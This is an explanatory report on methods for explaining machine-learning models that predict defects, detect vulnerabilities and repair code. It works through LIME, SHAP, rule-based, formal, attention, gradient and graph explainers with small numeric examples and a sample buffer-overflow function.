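# Explaining machine-learning models that predict defects, detect vulnerabilities and repair code

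## The models, and what it means to explain them

Software teams use machine-learning models to look for faults in code before users or attackers find them, and increasingly to repair those faults. *Defect prediction* estimates which files or changes are likely to contain bugs. *Vulnerability detection* decides whether a piece of code contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a model that does this is called a *detector*. *Automated program repair* generates a patch, which is an edit meant to remove a bug or vulnerability. These models output a number, a label or some changed lines. An explanation is any additional information meant to convey why the model produced that output, such as a score for each line of code, a rule or a paragraph of prose.

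### Three small examples

Meta's Diff Risk Score model estimates how likely an engineer's code change is to cause an outage. It takes a *diff*, the set of lines that the change adds and deletes, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, reproduce the warning that an engineer sees beside a high-risk diff. The warning includes a recommendation to write a fuller test plan, because the existing one is two characters long, and an explanation that the score is partly due to files in the diff having caused outages before.

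*Just-in-time* defect prediction judges a single change when someone submits it. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues argued for it in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013) with an example. Bob modifies a file. A year later his manager, Alice, learns from a model that works on whole files that the file is fault-prone. Alice no longer knows whose change caused the problem, and Bob would have to reconstruct what he was thinking. A warning at check-in would have reached Bob while he still remembered his reasoning.

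For vulnerability detection, take a C function that reads a name out of a network packet:

```c
int read_name(const unsigned char *packet) {
    char name[64];
    size_t len = packet[0];
    memcpy(name, packet + 1, len);
    return store(name, len);
}
```

The first byte of the packet gives a length, and `memcpy` copies that many bytes into a 64-byte array. A byte can hold values up to 255, so an attacker can send a packet that overwrites memory beyond the array. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software weakness, lists this as CWE-121, a stack-based buffer overflow. A typical detector returns only "vulnerable", perhaps with a probability.

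A repair model might insert `if (len > sizeof name) return -1;` before the copy. This stops the overflow, but if the packet contains fewer than `len` bytes, `memcpy` still reads past the packet's end. The patch looks complete, and "adds the missing bounds check" is a plausible justification for it, so a reviewer needs more than the justification.

### From measured features to agents

The models behind these outputs have changed a great deal, and the older ones were easier to understand. Kamei and colleagues described each code change with 14 measured factors, including the number of lines added, whether the change fixes an earlier bug, how many developers have touched the same files, and how many changes the author has made before. They measured how widely a change spreads across files using entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the modified lines that falls in file k. A change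 that modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files scores 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files, log₂ 3, gives 0.92, so the edits are close to evenly spread.

For most projects the labels came from the SZZ algorithm, which starts from a commit that fixes a bug, takes the lines that the fix altered, and traces them back to the change that last touched them. That earlier change counts as defect-inducing. A logistic regression then combined the factors x₁ to xₙ into a probability:

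p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

and flagged the change if p exceeded 0.5. Raising a factor xᵢ by one unit multiplies the odds of a defect, p/(1 − p), by e^bᵢ. Across 11 projects and more than 250,000 changes, the models caught 64% of the defect-inducing changes on average, and 34% of the changes they flagged were truly defect-inducing.

Such a model's coefficients are easy to read but also easy to overinterpret. Liu and colleagues describe logistic regression as a simple causal model, which seems too generous. Kamei and colleagues dropped the number of directories from their models because it was almost perfectly correlated with the number of files, so the coefficient for files partly reflects directories too. In their commercial projects, wider spread raised the predicted risk when the model predicted whether a change was defective, but lowered it when the model predicted defects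 per modified line. The factors also don't carry over everywhere. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's Prime Video, found that adding raw counts of changed lines made its risk model worse.

Random forests are harder to read. A forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of if-then tests, so nobody can follow the whole calculation, but an analyst can still rank the factors by importance. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which a forest using only each project's five most important factors kept 96% of the original accuracy.

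Neural networks take the code itself as input instead of the hand-picked factors. Some process it as a sequence of tokens (names, operators and brackets) and turn each token into a list of numbers. Others work on a *code graph*, with nodes for statements or expressions and edges for syntax, control flow or data flow. In the example above, a data-flow edge would connect two lines, the one that sets `len` and the one that copies. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. These parameters don't have names like "author experience". *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a literature review, found that only a few of the studies it covered explicitly addressed interpretability.

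Language models made better predictions but provided even less explanation for them. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) compared model types for Meta's risk score. According to Liu and colleagues, when Meta held back the riskiest 10% of changes, its logistic regression caught 27.9% of severe faults, while a language model fine-tuned on past changes caught over 40%. Liu and colleagues' own version puts the diff in a prompt and has Llama 3 70B, Meta's open-weight model, output a single token, 0 or 1. The software computes the risk from the model's numerical scores for those two tokens. It gives no reasons, and the warning screen shows only the line "The DRS LLM predicts high risk based on diff content."

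Today's systems are often agents, language models that run tools in a loop, and they combine detection and repair. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a pipeline in which agents search the Linux kernel for flaws, validate them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them and write patches. One run produced validated findings and patches for 948 vulnerabilities that let a user of a machine gain greater privileges on it. The model usage cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per vulnerability.

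### Who needs an explanation

At that price, the main constraint is human attention. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in May 2026 that the bottleneck in fixing such bugs is people's capacity to triage and report them and to design and deploy patches.

A developer with an alert has to decide whether it is real and then how to fix it. Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, point out that flagging a file as defective without further information gives the developer no clue what to look for. Tantithamthavorn, Cito and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for SE*, phrase the practitioner's question as "Why is this file predicted as defective?" For `read_name`, a good answer would be that `len` comes from the packet and the code never compares it with 64. That answer identifies the *root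 cause* (the condition and operation that together produce the fault) and implies the fix.

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a patch has a harder job, because the patch looks finished. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models patch six serious real vulnerabilities for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour, and few patches succeeded. Patches often covered only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a fragile guard that passed the tests but left the root cause in place.

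About two in every thousand code changes at Meta cause outages, so 100,000 changes would include some 200 harmful ones. If the system blocked the riskiest 10,000 changes and caught 40% of the harmful ones, it would stop 80 of the 200, and about 124 of every 125 blocked changes would have been harmless. Engineers who know this will want a specific reason before they spend an afternoon on extra tests. Meta now also uses the score for purposes other than blocking. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) lists about 20 features that depend on it, and by default only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest scores qualify for the company's automated landing route.

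The engineers who build the model care less about any single alert than about where the model goes wrong in general and whether it relies on a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the dataset but does not make code faulty. Cao and colleagues describe a method that learns short rules characterising the inputs a code model gets wrong.

Researchers seldom design explanations for a specific one of these readers. In their 2026 survey *From Black-Box to Glass-Box*, Le and Le judged that 8 of 59 studies built their explanations around a concrete role.

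### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model flagged a particular diff. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, for example that it tends to give higher scores to changes by newcomers. A developer who receives an alert usually wants a local explanation, while an engineer debugging the model usually wants a global one.

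Explanations also differ in where they come from. An *interpretable model*, such as a short decision tree or a regression on a few factors, is simple enough for a person to follow directly. For more complex models, people use an *explainer*, a method that produces an explanation of a model's output, commonly after the fact ("post-hoc" in the literature). Many explainers return an *attribution*, which scores each feature, token, line or graph edge for its part in one prediction. Some fit a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the complex one, usually around a single input. An interpretable model can therefore make the prediction itself or act as a surrogate for the model that made it, and only as a surrogate can it be wrong about how the prediction was made.

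Explainers also differ in the access they need. *Model-specific* methods use the internals of one family of models. *Model-agnostic* methods need only to submit inputs and record outputs, so they work on any model, including one available only through a company's API. LIME and SHAP are the best-known model-agnostic methods.

A language model's written reasoning is hard to place in this scheme. Le and Le classify *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before or with its answer, as built in rather than after the fact. But a reason written before the verdict may not have influenced it. Written explanations are nevertheless becoming more popular because they are easier to read. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to recommend accepting or rejecting a change and to list reasons. It chose this approach over LIME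 and SHAP partly because developers find their output hard to interpret in code review.

### Faithfulness, correctness and usefulness

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it describes what the model computed. It is *correct* if what it says about the code is true, regardless of what the model computed. It is *useful* if it helps its reader do their task. An explanation can easily have one of these properties and lack another.

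Suppose a programmer adds both missing checks to `read_name`, making it safe, but a detector still flags it because most functions with `memcpy` in its training data were vulnerable. An attribution that puts all the weight on `memcpy` is faithful, but it is false if read as a claim that the call is dangerous here. Now suppose a language model flags the original function and accurately describes the unchecked length, but would have flagged the safe version too. Its account is true of the code but does not describe what produced the verdict. Meta's line about "diff content" is both faithful and true, but an engineer could not use it.

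Liu and colleagues measured the correctness of their own remedy but made no claim about its faithfulness. They added up the model's attention weights, which govern how much each input token contributes at a given step, over *hunks* (contiguous blocks of changed lines) and highlighted the two hunks with the highest totals. They say outright that the weights need not reflect what caused the score. To measure correctness, they used outages for which engineers had marked the responsible lines. The two highlighted hunks included at least one such line in 53.85% of changes and covered 26.28% of the changed lines on average. Nearly all the coverage figures in the paper are multiples of 1/26, which suggests a small test set.

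Usefulness looked worse, as 48 of 55 pieces of feedback from engineers were negative. In written comments, engineers complained that test files and boilerplate were highlighted, and that they couldn't tell whether highlighted code had raised or lowered the risk. Dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback, so the ratio is weak evidence of what the average user thought, but the complaints are specific enough to take seriously.

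Terms vary between papers. Cao and colleagues use "correctness" for agreement with the model, which this report calls faithfulness, and "coherence" for agreement with prior knowledge. Many other papers use "fidelity" for faithfulness.

### The size and shape of the research

Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues found 24 relevant papers in 2023. Most were about classic models, and defect prediction was the most common task. Cao and colleagues reviewed 108 papers from 2012 to 2024, covering 23 software-engineering tasks. Nineteen of these papers concern defect prediction and 14 concern vulnerability detection. Only two concern program repair, the task where a wrong output goes straight into the code.

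About 34% of the 108 papers apply ready-made explanation toolkits that were not designed for code. Evaluation is limited. About 60% of the papers do not compare their method with any other, nearly a third offer only anecdotes or a user study, and 28.7% of the benchmarks are the researchers' own. The papers that do measure results use more than 30 metrics, with no agreed standard. Even in vulnerability detection, where eight of the 14 papers use at least two comparison methods, only two papers have any of those methods in common. It is therefore hard to tell from this literature which explainer is best, even for a single task.

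Its coverage ends in 2024, before agents took over much of the work. Le and Le searched in January 2026 and found 59 studies from 2019 onwards, 37 of them on language models, which they define to include older encoders such as BERT. Their search was narrower, so the lower total does not mean that the field shrank. None of the 59 studies had fully tested faithfulness, 16 had partly tested it, and 43 had not tested it at all. Only 4 of the 37 language-model studies had partly tested it, compared with 12 of the other 22.

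## How explanations are computed

Most explainers run the model on the original input and on altered versions of it, then attribute the difference in output to whatever changed. The methods differ in what they alter, how many alterations they try and how they summarise the results. These choices can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

Suppose a model scores the risk of a code change from two yes-or-no features, whether the change is large and whether its author is inexperienced. The score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with only a large change, 0.20 with only an inexperienced author, and 0.60 with both. The features reinforce each other, adding 0.20 and 0.10 separately but 0.50 together. To explain a score of 0.60, an attribution has to divide that 0.50 between the two features, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it.

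### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate model around one input. LIME first rewrites the input x as a string of ones and zeros that a person can interpret, with a one for each word or feature that is present. It then creates thousands of samples by switching off random subsets of the ones, and runs the original model f on each sample z. Samples close to the original count for more, with a weight that falls with distance D:

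π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², using at most a fixed number of features. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Two features give only four possible inputs, so the fit can use them all. If each feature switched off halves a sample's weight, the best-fitting line has coefficients of 0.33 for the large change and 0.23 for the inexperienced author. If all four inputs count equally, the coefficients are 0.30 and 0.20. As the width σ shrinks, they approach 0.40 and 0.30. The user's choice of σ can therefore raise the large-change coefficient by up to a third, and the model provides no basis for choosing σ.

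With the halving weights, the line also predicts 0.58 instead of 0.60 for the input it explains, because no straight line passes through all four scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well g fits the samples and showing the user the result.

LIME can still expose a bad model quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. This spurious feature came from the message headers and was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

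The time needed to compute an explanation depends on the model. Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same input can give different coefficients.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds to the payoff, taken over every order in which the players could join. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the Shapley value to a model's input features under the name SHAP.

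The invented example has two possible orders. If size comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20. If size comes second, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.60, an increase of 0.40. Its value is the average of the two increases, 0.30. Inexperience adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, which is the total rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

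For M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other features and f(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have the following three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the values sum to the model's score minus the baseline. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its value does not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves this uniqueness result in full.

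Despite their attractive properties, Shapley values do not predict what would happen if someone changed the input. Removing the large change lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.20, a drop of 0.40, although the Shapley value of size is 0.30. Removing the inexperienced author instead lowers the score by 0.30, although that feature's Shapley value is 0.20. The two drops sum to 0.70, more than the score's total rise, because each includes the extra 0.20 that appears only when both features are present.

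A feature's effect on the model's score may differ from its effect on the real risk of an outage. The model might have learned that large changes tend to come from teams whose systems break easily. If so, splitting a large change into five small ones would lower each one's score without preventing any outages. An engineer who reads "size: +0.30" as advice to split the change is assuming that size causes outages, which neither the model nor the explainer tests.

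Exact computation needs every combination of features. The 14 factors of Kamei and colleagues give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations, which is manageable. The short `read_name` function has 44 tokens and so about 18 trillion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the work by fitting a line to a sample of combinations, just as LIME does, but with different weights:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

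where k is the number of features present in z and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the line through the baseline and the actual score. In the invented example the line must pass through 0.10 and 0.60. It misses the other two scores by 0.10 each, and its coefficients are 0.30 and 0.20, the Shapley values. LIME's weights are heuristic choices, and Lundberg and Lee point out that they can break local accuracy, consistency or both.

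Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP uses the model's expected output given the features that are present. The usual baseline is the average prediction, not the score with every feature set to "no". Estimating the expected output properly is hard, and many implementations assume that features are independent and fill in missing values from other training examples. For code changes, this can produce impossible combinations, such as a change that modifies only one file but modifies files in ten directories. The attribution then depends partly on how the model scores impossible changes.

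Shapley values are easier to compute for some models. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). For a logistic regression, you can compute this by hand, but the values then add up to the log-odds, not the probability. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) extends SHAP to models made of many trees, such as the random forests common in defect prediction. The only earlier method for explaining individual predictions of such models lacked consistency, so it could give a feature less credit when the model changed to depend on it more.

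### PyExplainer's rules

LIME and SHAP both return one number per feature, so they cannot show that a commit's size matters mainly when its author is inexperienced. Pornprasit, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2021) designed *PyExplainer*, an explainer for just-in-time defect prediction that returns a rule instead. They also argued that LIME's random samples are often unlike the commit being explained, which makes the local model inaccurate.

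PyExplainer starts from real commits. It finds the training commits most similar to the flagged one and creates new, synthetic commits from them in two ways:

crossover: i₁ + (i₂ − i₁) × α, with α between 0 and 1

mutation: i₁ + (i₂ − i₃) × μ, with μ between 0.5 and 1

Here i₁, i₂ and i₃ are randomly chosen neighbours, each a list of feature values. Crossover creates a synthetic commit between two real ones. If one neighbour changed 80 lines and another 200, α = 0.5 gives a synthetic commit with 140. Mutation can produce values outside the neighbours' range. If the three neighbours changed 80, 40 and 200 lines and μ = 0.8, the formula gives 80 − 128 = −48 lines, so mutation can produce an impossible commit from real ones.

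The original model then labels the synthetic commits, and PyExplainer fits a local model to those labels using RuleFit. RuleFit grows small decision trees, turns their branches into candidate rules and runs a regression that gives each rule a coefficient. The explanation is the most important rule that has a positive coefficient and that the flagged commit satisfies. Pornprasit and colleagues give this example, where churn is the number of changed lines:

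Churn > 100 & #Reviewers < 2 ⇒ DEFECT

On 40,798 commits from the open-source projects OpenStack and Qt, PyExplainer's synthetic commits were at least 41% more similar to the explained commit than LIME's, and its local models were 18% to 38% more accurate.

The rule describes a pattern in the synthetic commits, which may or may not hold elsewhere. Despite the arrow in the rule, the original model could still score another commit with 150 changed lines and one reviewer as clean.

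### Formal explainers

Formal explainers do provide the missing guarantee. They translate the model into logic and use an automated reasoner to prove that certain feature values settle the prediction. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, state the condition for a set X of features. If the input has values v and the model κ assigns it class c, then X is sufficient when

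for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

An *abductive explanation* is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any feature makes it insufficient. A different sufficient set may still have fewer features. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can change the class if they vary while all the others stay fixed. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) presents an abductive explanation as the answer to why the model assigned class c, and a contrastive explanation as the answer to why it did not assign another class.

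The class and its explanation both depend on a threshold. In the invented example, suppose a team flags every change that scores above 0.50. The flagged change scores above 0.50 only with both features, so the only abductive explanation contains both, and altering either one clears the flag. At a threshold of 0.15, either feature alone is enough to flag the change, so there are two abductive explanations, and clearing the flag requires altering both features. At 0.25, size alone determines the class, so inexperience appears in no explanation, although its Shapley value for the score is still 0.20.

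To find an abductive explanation, the explainer starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. A feature stays free only if the reasoner finds that no combination of values for the free features could change the predicted class. Yu and colleagues illustrate this check with a small model that predicts whether a person earns under $50,000. The model adds up the outputs of three decision trees and predicts "under" when the total is below zero. One person's total is −0.4073. With only education and working hours fixed, the other features can raise the total to at most −0.0010, which is still below zero, so those two features are sufficient for the prediction.

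Education and marital status are also sufficient for the same person, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one pair to the other. Yu and colleagues therefore propose scoring each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. Education scores 1, and working hours and marital status score 0.5 each. To list the explanations, their algorithm uses a known duality. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Finding explanations of one kind therefore narrows the search for the other. Yu and colleagues also applied the method to just-in-time defect prediction.

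SHAP usually divides a model's score among its features, so it can give weight to a feature that moves the score without ever changing the predicted class, as inexperience does at the 0.25 threshold. This weakens Yu and colleagues' criticism that LIME and SHAP gave weight to "relationship", a feature that was irrelevant to this person's predicted class. A feature that moves only the score matters to a team that ranks changes by risk, but not to one that blocks changes above a cut-off.

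To provide this guarantee, the explainer needs a complete logical description of the model. The reasoning becomes slow as models grow, which makes the method impractical for large neural networks. The reasoner also checks every combination of values, including ones that never occur, so explanations are longer than necessary. For example, the explanation could include an extra feature just to account for a change that touches ten directories but only one file, which is impossible.

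A proof that an explanation is correct also depends on how "explanation" is defined. CRIL, a French computer-science laboratory, answered criticism of its formal explainer PyXAI by pointing out that the critics had used different definitions. In its example, a forest classifies an input as positive if A is above 5 and either A is not above 30 or B is false. For an input with A = 25 and B false, PyXAI treats each test as a separate condition and finds two minimal explanations, "A is above 5 and not above 30" and "A is above 5 and B is false". If an explanation has to consist of whole feature values, A = 25 is sufficient by itself. Both answers are correct under their own definitions, but a user would draw different conclusions from them about whether B matters.

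### Attention weights

Models that process code as tokens have no short list of named features, so most of their explainers score tokens or lines. The scores that take the least computation come from *attention*, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens.

For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It multiplies one token's query with every token's key and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The token's new representation is the average of all the values, using those weights:

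Attention(q, k, v) = softmax(qkᵀ / √d) v

Here d is the length of each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, used attention weights to study CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models pre-trained on code, on three tasks that included documenting code and fixing buggy Java methods. For each token a model produced, they added up its weights on the input tokens by type, such as method name, local variable or language keyword. They then divided each total by the number of tokens of that type, since a method has one name but many brackets. When writing documentation, the models put most weight on the method's name and arguments. When fixing bugs, they spread the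 weights more evenly. GraphCodeBERT, whose pre-training includes data flow, put more weight on structural tokens than CodeBERT did.

Such averages describe where a model's attention goes, but it is doubtful whether they explain its output. A token can have a large weight but a value vector that barely affects the result. After the first layer, the representation at each position already mixes information from other tokens, so a later layer's weight on `memcpy` is partly a weight on those tokens. A standard transformer with six layers and eight attention heads per layer has 48 sets of weights for each pass over the code, and averaging them can hide a head that matters. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues kept the six layers they examined separate.

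Attention weights are never negative, however they are averaged, so they cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the score. Engineers at Meta complained about this when Liu and colleagues showed them highlighted code.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient does have a sign. It measures how fast the output would change if one input number increased slightly. Suppose the invented risk model also accepts values between 0 and 1 and computes

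r = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.20ab

where a stands for size and b for inexperience. This formula gives the same four scores as before. The derivative with respect to a is 0.20 + 0.20b, which is 0.40 when b = 1. The derivative with respect to b is 0.10 + 0.20a, or 0.30 when a = 1. For this model the gradients equal the drops from removing each feature.

For code, the input numbers are the entries of each token's vector. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares explainers for vulnerability detectors. One explainer multiplies each entry by its gradient and adds up the products to score the token. This method is very fast because a network computes all the gradients in a single backward pass. It can fail badly when the output is saturated. If two `memcpy` calls each push a detector's output close to 1, a small change to either call has almost no effect, and both can get scores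 near zero.

*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by starting from a reference input x′ and averaging the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

In the invented model, with a = b = 0 as the reference, the average gradients are 0.30 and 0.20. They match the Shapley values because the formula is simple, but the two methods generally differ for a neural network. For any differentiable model, the scores sum to the output at x minus the output at x′.

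Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT have a similar aim, but they pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. DeepLIFT compares each input with a reference value, and its scores also sum to the difference in output. Lundberg and Lee show that DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values if the features are independent and the network is linear, but real networks are nonlinear.

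The user has to choose the reference, and code has no natural choice comparable to a black image, which is still an image. A row of zero vectors is not a program, and neither are the points between the reference and the real function, because their vectors don't correspond to any token.

### GNNExplainer

Many vulnerability detectors run a graph neural network on a code graph. Each layer updates every node's vector using information from the node's neighbours. The detector then combines the node vectors into one and computes the probability that the code is vulnerable. A natural explanation is the part of the graph that the prediction depends on.

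An explainer can test one edge at a time. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes this simple baseline, *occlusion*, which scores an edge by how much the output changes without it. Occlusion misses edges that matter only in combination, though. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, instead search for a whole subgraph G_S that is as informative as possible about the prediction Y:

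maximise MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is fixed once the model is trained, so the goal is to find a small subgraph on which the model's prediction is as certain as possible. On its own, this criterion would give a high score to a subgraph on which a detector confidently classifies vulnerable code as safe. To explain a particular class, Ying and colleagues avoid this problem by maximising the probability of the class the model originally predicted.

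A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, so GNNExplainer doesn't test them separately. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and multiplies the edge by it. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to minimise

−log P(Y = y | A ⊙ σ(M))

where A is the table of edges, y is the predicted class, M holds the adjustable numbers, σ squeezes them into the range 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Extra terms in the loss penalise large masks and push each value towards 0 or 1. At the end GNNExplainer drops the edges with low values and returns the rest.

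Ying and colleagues report that the search often finds good explanations, but it can stop at a local optimum. The penalties also affect which edges are kept. The search optimises a graph of partial edges, but the final subgraph includes or excludes each edge entirely, so the model's prediction may change on that subgraph.

Li, Wang and Nguyen (2021), in *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations*, applied GNNExplainer to their detector IVDetect, which represents code as graphs with a node for each statement and edges for data and control dependencies. In one example, a flawed Linux driver copies a command from a user's memory twice. It sizes a buffer from the first copy, but another thread can change the command before the second. The statements that Li and colleagues list from the explanation include the second copy but not the first, although the root cause involves both.

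GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph that is *sufficient* for the prediction. Its objective does not ensure that the subgraph is *necessary*, so the model might still call the code vulnerable without it. For example, if a function has two unchecked `memcpy` calls and either would trigger the detector, a subgraph around one call is sufficient, but removing it leaves the prediction unchanged because the other call remains.

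Several other explainers work on the same graphs. PGExplainer trains a second model to predict masks, so it can explain a new graph without searching again, but it needs the training data. SubgraphX uses a tree search to try different subgraphs, and GNN-LRP scores paths through the graph instead of single edges.

### CFExplainer

A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to the input that would change the output. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, built CFExplainer to find the fewest edges whose removal makes a detector change its verdict from vulnerable to safe:

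minimise d(G̃, G) such that the prediction for G̃ differs from the prediction for G

G̃ is the altered graph, and d could be the number of edges removed. Chu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a flaw in the video library FFmpeg. A web server sends FFmpeg the size of the next chunk of data, and FFmpeg accepts a negative number. It then uses that number to compute a buffer size, which leads to an overflow. An explanation based on sufficiency highlights the statements that write to the buffer. The counterfactual explanation removes one data-flow edge, which runs from the line that parses the chunk size to the line that computes the buffer size, and this shows where the negative number comes from.

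CFExplainer also learns a mask by gradient descent, but with a different loss:

L = α × P(original class | masked graph) + (1 − α) × distance(masked graph, original graph)

The first term decreases as the detector's confidence in its original prediction drops, and the second penalises removing edges. A higher α makes the prediction more likely to change but means removing more edges.

The formula at the top specifies a minimal change that flips the model's prediction, but the software does not guarantee one. After 800 rounds of training, CFExplainer removes a fixed number of edges, eight by default, even if removing fewer would flip the prediction or removing that many does not. Chu and colleagues therefore measure how often the prediction flips. As an optional step, they try every combination of the selected edges, at most 255 for eight edges, and keep those that flip the prediction, so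 each remaining explanation is a verified counterfactual for the model.

CFExplainer optimizes its mask by gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the detector's output with respect to each edge. An ordinary query does not return that derivative, so in practice a user needs a copy of the model. The CFExplainer paper nevertheless describes the method as a black-box one that needs only the detector's outputs.

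### SIVAND

*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) borrows *delta debugging* from software testing. Programmers use it to shrink a large input that crashes a program to a small one that still crashes it. The paper's tool, SIVAND, shrinks a piece of code as long as a model's prediction stays the same, so it needs only the model's outputs.

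SIVAND splits the code into two parts and tests each part alone. If neither part gives the original prediction, it tests the code with each part removed, and if that doesn't preserve the prediction either, it splits the code into smaller parts. Suppose a function has eight tokens and the prediction depends on tokens 3 and 6 together. Neither half contains both, so SIVAND splits the code into quarters. It can remove tokens 1 and 2, then 7 and 8, then 4, then 5. Tokens 3 and 6 remain, and removing either changes the prediction, so the search stops.

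The result is *1-minimal*, which means that removing any one remaining token changes the prediction. A smaller result may still exist, because removing two tokens at once might leave the prediction unchanged. The number of model runs can grow with the square of the code's length. According to *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022), SIVAND took hundreds of hours to process 10,000 functions, or a minute or more for each.

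Rabin and colleagues tested SIVAND on models that name methods and models that find misused variables. They could often remove 90% or more of the code. In one case, the model code2vec correctly predicted the name `onCreate` for a method from an Android app, and SIVAND reduced the method to this:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The reduced method no longer contains the references to Android or the keyword `super`, which would have shown that the method overrides another of the same name. The task hides the method's own name, so the model needed only the call to `onCreate` in the body to predict it. Rabin and colleagues also found that code2vec's attention weights correlated poorly with the tokens that remained, which is further reason not to treat attention as an explanation.

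### Altered code that is not a program

The intermediate scores make it less certain that code2vec ignored everything except that one call. The probability of `onCreate` started at 1.0, fell to 0.46 partway through, rose to 0.86 after further deletions and ended at 0.79. Deleting irrelevant text should not make a model more confident. The scores probably swung because the training data contained nothing like these fragments, so the model's outputs on them are weak evidence of how it handles normal code.

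This problem affects every method that deletes tokens. LIME chooses at random how many tokens to keep, so on average it removes about half of them. From `read_name` it might produce this:

```c
int ( unsigned packet ) char [ 64 ; len = 0 memcpy name + , ;
```

LIME removes random tokens from the code, and the result often does not compile. A graph-based detector may be unable to process it, since building the graph requires a parser. A token-based detector still returns a probability, and LIME fits a linear model to thousands of these probabilities. SIVAND discards fragments that do not parse, but only for models that require valid syntax, and code that parses can still be unlike anything in the training data.

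Removing a small part of the input can do more damage to code than to a photograph or prose. A photograph with a grey patch and a review with a missing adjective are both still recognisable, but removing one bracket from code can break its structure, and removing a declaration can leave a name on another line undefined.

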